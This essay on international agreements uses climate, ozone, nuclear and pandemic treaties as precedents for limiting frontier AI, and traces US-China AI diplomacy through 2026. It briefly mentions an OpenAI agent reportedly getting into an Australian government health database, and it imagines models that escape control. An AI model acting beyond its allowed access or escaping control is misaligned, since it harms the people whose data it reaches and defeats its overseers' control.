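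More encouragingly, Barrett and Dannenberg's formula implies that players can tolerate a wider range when they face a larger loss. If the disaster had cost each student €100 instead of €15, the widest workable range would have been about 105 chips, and in theory even the groups facing 100 to 200 could have cooperated. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test a loss that large. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be a far greater loss than any in these games, so governments that took it seriously might hold back without knowing where the danger point was. But they might also sacrifice far more by holding back, especially if they thought it meant giving up a decisive lead over a rival.

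AI also differs from the games in how a disaster would happen. The students' contributions added up, so one player could make up for another's shortfall. If a single developer could cause a catastrophe alone, the others' restraint would not prevent it. Suppose the danger point is a capability level of 100, and ten developers privately estimate it at anywhere from 80 to 120. The developer that estimates 120 will go past 100 while thinking it is being careful. A shared estimate would help even if it was imprecise, because the decision would no longer rest with the most optimistic developer. This seems to me a better argument for an AI panel than the one from the students' games.

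### When some players start out poorer

Everyone in the German experiments began with the same money, and the fair share was obvious. Tavoni and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, made the players unequal. As Hurlstone and colleagues describe the experiment, groups of six played ten rounds with a threshold that everyone knew. For the first three rounds, the software made three players contribute the maximum and the other three nothing, so half of each group entered the fourth round poorer. After that, all six chose how much to contribute. A group that missed the threshold faced a 50% chance of losing all its remaining money.

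Tavoni and colleagues found that inequality made groups less likely to reach the target. When players couldn't communicate, they tended to continue the pattern that the software had started, in which the rich paid much less than the poor. The players in these groups had all the facts, including the threshold, the odds and what each player had paid, but they still had to settle who should pay the rest.

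In other groups, the players could announce in the fourth and seventh rounds what they intended to contribute. The announcements were not binding, but they greatly raised the success rate. Rich players in successful groups tended to signal early that they would pay more, and poor players trusted them enough to keep contributing. By the end, these groups had largely closed the gap between rich and poor.

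The experiment is the clearest evidence here that a dispute over shares can prevent a deal even when the facts are settled. It also suggests that such disputes can be fairly easy to resolve if the better-off side makes the first move. But the players had advantages that governments lack. They could all see what the others had paid, and rich players did not have to worry that poorer ones would later use the money they gave up to coerce them.

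### What governments argue about at the IPCC

In *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, Hai (2025) studied what governments do when scientists become more certain. He used records of the sessions at which governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. For 574 scientific statements in six reports, from the assessment rounds of 2013–14 and 2021–23, he recorded which countries objected to the scientists' wording and which defended it. His sample has 86 countries, which form 3,655 pairs.

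The wording of scientific summaries matters in later negotiations. At the December 2023 climate talks, the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding, claimed there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels. It could point to the latest IPCC summary on cutting emissions, which mentions a phase-out only once, in passing. Fossil-fuel producers had lobbied successfully against such language while governments were approving the text. China had proposed softer wording, and India and Saudi Arabia had wanted to delete the phrase.

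Hai expected two kinds of conflict. Large polluters might dispute the science with countries that emit little, because weaker science would justify smaller cuts. They might also argue with one another over who should make the cuts. Older industrial countries such as the United States and Britain prefer to stress how fast emissions are growing in China and India, while China and India prefer to stress who has emitted the most historically.

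Hai placed each country on a scale according to its objections. Voting records in the UN General Assembly explained 48% of the variation in countries' positions on the scale, and total emissions explained 13%. The United States stood near one end and India near the other, though both are large emitters. Hai concluded that the conflict was mainly over how to divide the burden, and less over how strong the science should be.

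UN votes are only a stand-in for that conflict. They measure how far a government supports a US-led international order, and that support reflects the country's wealth, colonial history and alliances as well as its view of who should cut emissions. A government that opposes Washington on most subjects might also oppose it on climate wording out of habit. Hai got similar results when he replaced the UN votes with a measure of countries' positions in climate talks, so habit is less likely to be the full explanation.

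Who speaks may also partly explain the small role of emissions. Hai treated silence as a middle position, and many small countries stay silent because they send few delegates. If Tuvalu sent as many experts as Saudi Arabia, the conflict between polluters and vulnerable countries might look larger.

Hai then asked whether the conflict changes with scientific certainty. The IPCC labels nearly all of its statements by how confident the scientists are, and he converted the labels into a scale from 1 (most certain) to 4 (least certain). He gave each pair of countries a score of 100 on a statement if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides and 0 if they did not engage with each other. Countries further apart in their UN voting had lower scores, but the gap was smaller for less certain statements. For each standard deviation of distance in UN voting, a pair's score fell by about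 0.24 points on the most certain statements and by about 0.15 on the least certain.

The difference comes from an interaction term of 0.03 (standard error 0.014), which is statistically significant at the 5% level. Hai describes the term as negative in his text, but it is positive in his table, and only the positive sign fits his interpretation. Uncertainty did not detectably affect conflict between countries with different levels of emissions, where the matching term was almost exactly zero.

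These scores are tiny on a 200-point scale because most pairs of countries never engage with each other over most statements. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 of the 574 statements and disagreed on 22. For a pair at opposite ends of the UN voting scale, moving from the most certain science to the least certain would raise the average score by 0.37. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, that rise would mean about two fewer disagreements across all six reports.

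Hai's explanation is that when a finding is uncertain, large polluters such as China and the United States can both support wording that stresses the uncertainty, since both would like smaller cuts. Once the finding is firm, they can no longer weaken it together and instead argue about which of them it singles out. He rightly called the result "only suggestive", because the analysis covers all pairs of countries, not just large polluters, and the estimate for the most opposed pairs is imprecise. The topics could matter too. Scientists are very sure how much each region has emitted, and countries would dispute a sentence about that at any level of confidence. Hai compared statements within the same section of a report, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

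### Certain about what?

The experiments suggest that firmer science helps people cooperate, but Hai's study suggests that it gives governments more to argue about. One reason for the difference is that the students who succeeded knew the exact point at which disaster would strike, while climate scientists still cannot say where the most dangerous tipping points are. They have instead become certain that people are warming the planet, which the IPCC considered an open question in 1990 and called "unequivocal" by 2021.

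The outcomes also differ, since Barrett and Dannenberg counted groups that avoided a disaster, while Hai counted arguments over wording. More argument does not have to mean less cooperation. In the earlier bargaining example, a rise in the shared estimate of risk made a deal possible and also started the quarrel over its terms. Governments that quietly agree on a vague summary may be further from an effective treaty than governments that fight over a precise one. Hai made a similar point about the Paris Agreement on climate change, which attracted many countries but relies on voluntary commitments.

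Whether firmer science would make an AI agreement easier depends largely on what researchers find. If they showed that every model above some measurable level of ability escaped control, each developer that expected to be harmed by the resulting disaster would have its own reason to stay below that level. A finding that most of the danger came from the largest American projects would be just as useful, but very hard for the US government to accept.

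Neither body of evidence covers the hardest parts of the AI problem. The students could not hide what they had contributed, and none of them could gain power over the others by breaking a promise. In Hai's study, dozens of governments were negotiating a text by consensus, whereas limits on frontier AI depend mainly on two rivals that could fail to agree whatever other countries thought of the science.

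Governments also cannot bargain over each line of the UN AI panel's reports the way they do with the IPCC's summaries. That should keep the findings clearer, but the bargaining may move to other matters, such as the choice of experts. A government can also more easily ignore a finding it never endorsed, whereas the United Arab Emirates felt it had to quote the IPCC.

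## How did earlier treaties settle who pays and who benefits?

Better evidence about a shared danger has not always led governments to better agreements. They reached their most successful one, on the ozone layer, before scientists had established what was causing the worst damage. They broadly agree about the danger of pandemics, but still can't bring into force the treaty they adopted in 2025.

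### Ozone: paying countries to join

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole, and research aircraft were over Antarctica collecting the measurements that would settle the question. But the negotiators had a plausible theory and knew that CFCs stay in the air for decades, so waiting for proof could cause lasting damage.

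Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries, which used about 85% of the world's CFCs, promised to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries could delay their cuts for ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. The protocol also banned members from buying CFCs from non-members.

The grace period did not persuade China or India to join. The two countries had about two billion people, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world use in 1986. Neither was close to that level, but both were building refrigerator industries. Their governments argued that rich countries had caused the problem and that poorer ones should not have to pay Western companies for substitutes. They also had bargaining power, because their future growth could have undone much of the other countries' cuts.

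In 1988 an international scientific review confirmed that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. Two years later, in London, governments replaced the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut with a complete phase-out and created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for it. The stronger evidence had led to a stricter limit, which made the dispute over funding more urgent.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up CFCs. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with CFCs and $12 million without them, the fund would pay the extra $2 million. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992 respectively. Developed and developing countries each had seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and a contested decision needed a majority of each group. The White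 House had opposed the fund until shortly before the London meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, and the amended treaty specifies that the fund does not set a precedent. The treaty also acknowledges that developing countries' compliance would depend on the promised money and technology.

This looks like a successful side payment, though the limits on trade with countries outside the treaty also gave both countries a reason to join. The fund has now committed more than $4 billion, which exceeds the initial price. Developing countries stopped producing CFCs for nearly all uses by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

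The countries that paid had an unusually easy choice. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and could sell the replacements. An American government analysis found that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. The leading countries therefore already had good reasons to act when the fund settled the dispute with latecomers.

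### Climate: a principle without a formula

When governments signed the UN's climate convention in 1992, scientists could not yet say with confidence that people had warmed the planet. The convention gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country had to help, but those that had emitted more and could afford more were supposed to go first. The convention did not specify how much more each of these countries should do, or when countries such as China would be rich enough to join them. In 1995 governments agreed that the next treaty would add no new obligations for developing countries.

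In July 1997, five months before countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries to cut emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. The protocol set binding targets only for industrial countries. President Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate for approval, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

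The vote is good evidence that the division of the burden mattered, but senators could have had other reasons to support the resolution. Some doubted the science. Robert Byrd, one of its sponsors, represented West Virginia, where a treaty would have hurt coal miners even if it also bound China. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments avoided the old division by letting every country choose its own target, which left open who should do more when the targets added up to too little.

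In 2009, rich countries also committed to a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. They first reached it in 2022, with $115.9 billion, and the total rose to $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

Whether developed countries have kept their climate finance promise depends on what counts as finance. In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) traced $60.4 billion in payments for 2024. Official figures for public finance, which mostly record commitments, show $101.6 billion. Some of the difference may be delay, because donors pay for a dam or a railway over several years. Low-income countries received only 7% of the 2024 total, and most of the public money took the form of loans, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver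 $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. A donor can therefore accurately say that it helped to beat the target even if little of the money reached poor countries.

In 2024 governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, alongside a broader aim of $1.3 trillion from all public and private sources. Thwaites (2026), in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31*, judged that funding was still far from both. Funding would have to grow about 7.4% a year to rise from $136.7 billion in 2024 to $300 billion in 2035, compared with 3% growth between 2023 and 2024.

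Most donors' previous climate-finance pledges expired in 2025, and by November 2026 only five countries had announced new multi-year ones. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculated that governments had pledged about $12 billion a year in public money for the rest of the decade, down from about $40 billion. The United States had withdrawn from international climate efforts, and Germany, France and Japan had not yet announced their plans. Total climate finance may not fall as far, because direct public spending has been only about a third of it and other donors may still make pledges. But a country that had cut its emissions in return for this money would now have reason to regret doing so.

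The COP31 climate talks in Antalya that month ended without an overall pact. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries complained about finance and the lack of a decision on a $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the European Union's tactics and reported that many developing countries had been willing to adopt the pact despite its weak finance terms. If so, the final obstacle was the lack of a commitment to curb fossil fuels, not poorer countries' demands for more money.

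*COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that António Guterres said afterwards, "There is no ambiguity in the science." His statement fits Hai's finding that governments argue over burdens even when the science is firm. Scientific progress may still have helped, since without it governments might not have been discussing an end to fossil fuels at all.

### Is the conflict between countries or within them?

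Many scholars attribute weak climate policy to free-riding. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018, revised and published in 2020), Aklin and Mildenberger argued that the evidence for this view was weak. Drawing on quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, they argued that conflict between winners and losers within countries explained climate policy better.

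On this account, a government adopts a carbon tax when those who want it, such as makers of wind turbines and voters worried about floods, defeat those who would lose from it, such as coal companies. Other countries' actions matter much less. For example, the European Union and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, even though Bush had pulled the United States, then the world's largest emitter, out of it the year before and left them to carry more of the burden.

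Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested predictions the standard theory does not make. The theory does not require countries to copy one another's policies or to do nothing without a treaty. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it in one country. If that country cares only about itself, it will make every cut that costs less than $10 a tonne, whatever others do and whether or not it has signed a treaty. It will still free-ride by refusing a cut that costs $50 a tonne, even though that cut would be worth $100 to the world.

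This is a strong objection to using Kyoto as a test, because Europe could have acted for its own benefit and still done far less than the world needed. But it doesn't show that free-riding explains climate policy. In their *Reply*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained that supporters of the free-riding explanation still lacked empirical evidence. The two explanations are also compatible, since a coal company can cite the risk of Chinese free-riding to defeat a law it would have opposed anyway.

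Later experiments in ten major emitting countries, reported in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023), found that a country's unconditional pledges increased public support in other countries for ambitious policy, but a promise to act if others did had no such effect. People therefore do seem to care what other countries do, though public opinion is only one influence on governments.

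The dispute matters for side payments because money sent to a foreign government may never reach the people who are blocking a deal. The Multilateral Fund avoided this problem by paying for changes to particular factories. In a climate agreement, West Virginia's miners would have needed compensation from the US government, whatever it had agreed with China.

### Nuclear arms: two classes of state

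When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, governments already knew what nuclear weapons could do but were less sure how far they would spread. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections of its nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised a right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised the fullest possible exchange of it. All members, including the five with weapons, also undertook to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for this, but the duty to stay without weapons applied as soon as a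 country joined.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory. Indian governments wanted the same rights as China, which the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons because it had tested its first bomb in 1964. Their objection did not depend on doubts about how destructive the weapons were. In 1974, India tested its own device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export rules, but in 2008 they exempted India, which gained access to civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons or joining the treaty.

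Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine now have nuclear weapons. It is hard to know how much the treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology contributed. Many members had never wanted a bomb, and others gained security when their neighbours gave up the option. West Germany and Japan had American protection, as did South Korea, which the United States pressed in the mid-1970s to drop plans that could have led to a bomb. That protection was probably worth more to these countries than help with a reactor.

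Disarmament has been slower than many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hoped. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have them. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the members without weapons a chance to demand more disarmament before renewing it. They gave up their best opportunity to make renewal depend on results in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely alongside new promises that included a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty the following year, but it has never entered into force. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

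Another weakness of such exchanges is that a state may be unable to recover what it gave up if the other side breaks its promises. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for reactor fuel, American aid and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014, and Ukraine could not get the warheads back. Historians disagree about how useful they would have been, because Ukraine did not have full operational control of them.

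### Pandemics: samples for vaccines

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to help prevent another pandemic like covid-19. WHO and Brazil wrote in allAfrica's *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (2026) that covid-19 had killed up to 20 million people and that the chance of another pandemic within a decade was close to one in four. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part in the final deal. The remaining members largely agreed about the danger but postponed their hardest dispute, over an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS).

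The annex would ask countries to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly, so that scientists could start work on tests and vaccines. A country that does this loses some control over valuable information, and reporting an outbreak can bring travel bans. In return, it would get access to the tests and vaccines. The main agreement already sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their output available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. Companies made about 11 billion doses of covid vaccine in 2021, so if all of them had taken part, WHO would have had about 2.2 billion doses. COVAX, the main scheme for sharing vaccines at the time, delivered just under a billion that year.

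Countries had agreed on 20%, but not on who would owe it or when. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would bind companies as soon as they received pathogens or data. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the European Union and other industrial countries warned that applying the full terms from the earliest stages of research would slow that research, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

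Two designs were under discussion by July 2026. Under the African countries' "federated" model, countries would keep the samples and raw data, and users would sign binding terms to gain access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would build on existing laboratories and databases, with different terms for different kinds of access. At the September round, developing countries united behind binding contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). By November, Algeria was warning on behalf of African countries against "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

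Part of this disagreement is factual. Researchers could study whether signing a contract delays vaccine work, or whether anyone can reliably trace a genetic sequence through several laboratories. But European countries host large drug companies, while many African countries waited for vaccines during covid, so each side has a reason to emphasise a different risk.

Developing countries' bargaining power is also uncertain. Love (2026) argued in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding pathogens gives them little leverage because a manufacturer can often get the same virus elsewhere. He recommended imposing the duty to share when a company seeks permission to sell its product. Companies cannot avoid that step, but the most lucrative markets are mostly in rich countries, so developing countries would still need those governments' cooperation.

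WHO's members did not finish the annex by their assembly in May 2026, and on 22 May they extended the negotiations by a year. WHO and Brazil asked leaders to treat 17 July as the new deadline, but members missed that date too. Nine rounds have ended without agreement, the latest in November. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported that the Brazilian co-chair said after that round that negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, and that further rounds would follow in January, February and March. The assembly is due to consider the annex in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The Pandemic Agreement cannot enter into force until members adopt the annex.

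### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

| Case | Cost of substitutes | States needed | Ease of verification | Military value of what states give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Low for the main producers | Few producers, then large future users | High, because air samples reveal large violations | Slight |
| Climate | Once high, now much lower for electricity and cars | All large emitters | Fairly high for fossil fuels | Moderate, through industry and fuel |
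| Nuclear arms | Low for protected allies, high for others | Every state able to build a bomb | Good for declared material, poor for secret sites | Very high |
| Pandemics | Low for companies that can find another sample | States with outbreaks and states with vaccine makers | Good for doses, poor for genetic sequences | Slight |
| Frontier AI | High, unless safer methods work equally well | The United States and China, then others | Good for large data centres, poor for copied models | Probably very high |

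The ozone agreement is the most attractive precedent for AI, but probably the least similar. Refrigerators work just as well without CFCs, whereas a company that stops at a less capable model gives up what it was trying to build. A safety technique that let developers build equally capable models without the danger would make AI much more like ozone. Climate diplomacy offers an example of how substitutes can help. Although the pact in Antalya failed, about 80 countries backed a goal of getting 35% of the energy that consumers use from electricity by 2035. Cheap solar panels and batteries have made that goal look more like an investment than a sacrifice.

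An AI agreement needs fewer countries at the start than one on climate or pandemics, but it must include the United States and China. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, worked for several years without China and India. India's position in AI today is more like theirs in 1990, since it could undo part of an agreement by building a frontier model. Judging by the protocol's Multilateral Fund, paying such a country to join can work if the payment covers a definite cost. Replacing the gas in a factory has such a cost, but nobody knows what India would lose by accepting a permanent limit on its AI models.

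Verification is harder to compare because some parts of AI development are easier to detect than others. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was emitting a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. Large AI training runs might be similarly easy to detect. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a single run could need five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. He also described a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. But he acknowledged that training spread across many sites would weaken the case for controlling AI through chips. A finished model is harder to track because, as with a virus's genetic sequence, anyone who has it can copy it and send it abroad.

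AI differs most from ozone and pandemics in its military value. CFCs had almost no military value. Armed forces relied on related gases to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but governments could make exceptions for these uses. Advanced AI could help with cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons design, so a share of the economic gains might not compensate a country for falling behind a rival.

The NPT is the only one of the four agreements that covers something comparable to AI in military usefulness, and it left the strongest countries' weapons in place. An AI treaty built the same way would let the United States and China keep their most capable systems while other countries promised not to build any. India would have the same reason to object as it had in 1968. Such a treaty would also do little about dangers from the leading countries' own models, which those countries would have to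 limit themselves. The better nuclear precedent for such limits is arms control between Washington and Moscow, in which each side gave up something of military value because the other did too.

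## What has stood in the way of AI agreements so far?

The United States and China have not yet bargained over AI the way the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over how many missiles each could keep. None of the main declarations, UN votes and bilateral deals on AI in 2025 and 2026 limited the models that either country may train, so neither government has had to turn down a treaty that required major concessions. But the United States has turned down proposals that required far less, including a statement of principles and a committee of scientists. Its reasons, and the terms that other governments set, help explain why talks on limits have not begun.

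### Paris and Delhi

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Delegates had a common account of the evidence, because the joint scientific report that governments had backed at Bletchley had come out less than two weeks earlier. About sixty countries, including China, India and France, signed a declaration in favour of safe, inclusive and sustainable AI and wider access to it, but the United States and Britain did not.

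The United States and Britain gave nearly opposite reasons for not signing the declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the declaration was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was trying to stay close to Washington, which the British government denied.

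Neither country objected to paying, because the declaration's promises of wider access did not commit anyone to pay. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, makes it even less likely that the language of sharing kept the United States out. More than eighty countries, this time including the United States as well as China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives and said AI's benefits should reach all of humanity. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that on the summit's last scheduled day, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Washington was evidently able to hold that position and still promise to share, as long as no institution was responsible for carrying out the promise.

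### A panel that could not regulate anyone

The United States let the UN General Assembly create its scientific panel on AI without a vote in August 2025. A month later, it spoke against the UN's other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* recounts. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117–2 to appoint the panel's forty members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China and most US allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

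Sovereignty, meaning a government's refusal to let outsiders have authority over what happens in its own country, explains this vote much better than a dispute over burdens does. The panel can't regulate, tax or inspect anyone, and its reports don't take chips away from American companies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) describes the same attitude in June. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was talking to allies about responses to certain security threats, though it opposed working with international bodies on rules for AI.

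However, a government can invoke sovereignty to protect an interest. A respected panel could make a later refusal to limit AI harder to defend, and the United States, which has three quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters, would have the most to lose from such limits. The panel's work also touches on how AI's benefits are shared. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), published by the American think tank AEI, asked whether the UN wanted the best possible research on safety or rules that served a "distributional objective". The American government did not give this concern as its reason. Still, developing countries would have less reason to support a UN process that left out benefit sharing, and including it gives American critics a reason to distrust the process.

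The Dialogue avoided a similar vote when it met in Geneva in July 2026. It ended with a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments did not have to approve line by line. The meeting therefore showed what countries wanted, including developing countries' requests for resources and a voice, but not what any of them would refuse. The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

### A week of appeals in New York

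On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway published their call for control of frontier AI models. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, it sought independent evaluation and testing before deployment, common standards, and the exploration of an international institution. The 22 leaders who backed it at launch represented about one in nine UN members. Neither Finland nor Norway has a frontier developer, so the tests they proposed would mostly burden companies elsewhere. That doesn't make the proposal insincere, but supporting it was less of a burden for them than it would be for the United States.

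The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. President Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He also promised to encourage the technology instead of restraining it, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). His rejection was about sovereignty, while his promise was about domestic policy. A government that objected only to the UN could have rejected Guterres's framework and still restrained its own companies.

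On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. France's foreign minister chaired the meeting, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended and urged governments to cooperate. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

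Although delegates had a recent incident, an expert brief from the UN panel and warnings from two of the leading developers to consider, the United States and China took opposite positions. Kratsios said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China favoured a larger role for international cooperation. The meeting was a briefing, so neither country had to vote on a limit. China risked little by supporting international rules, because as a permanent member it could veto any that the Council tried to impose.

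### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two countries did agree on something that week. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed to Chinese officials that each government warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a channel for communication rather than a treaty. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Beijing had wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue.

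Six days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced the channel and set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House called the latter the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI.

The fact sheet did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By 17 November, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

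This vagueness made the channel easy to accept. Without a definition, neither side could easily accuse the other of breaking a promise by staying silent about an accident, so there was little to verify. A government could still lose by reporting an escaped AI agent, because the report exposes a weakness, as reporting a disease outbreak does, and may also reveal how capable its models are. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recalled that after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

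One of the experts Lim and Kok interviewed, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, thought the channel was promising because the two countries only had to recognise that they were vulnerable to the same accidents, and did not have to trust each other first. Another, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expected it to do little to reduce competition. Both can be right, because the channel could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident without making the accident any less likely.

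The United States and China did not trust each other. On 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless. Bessent had described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he added that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

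Taken literally, Bessent's claim expresses an extreme concern for relative gains. If losing the lead is worse than any accident, Washington should refuse every limit that might cost it the lead, even one that would make both countries much safer. Bessent may have been exaggerating for an audience. But the talks followed the same logic, since the Americans offered to exchange warnings but excluded the chips that sustain their lead from the negotiations.

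### Shenzhen, and then Miami

The two governments had promised another exchange on AI in November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. The article also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

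Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, carried in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence, energy and farm products. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out that the account did not describe any specific safety mechanism.

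The next day, Bessent announced a more definite result, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention the new agreement and that neither side has explained how it would work.

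Compliance with an enforceable version would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may struggle to tell an officer who checks each target an AI system suggests from one who approves them all. The public statements from Shenzhen did not mention inspection, perhaps because the two governments thought it was unnecessary for a statement of principle or would not work.

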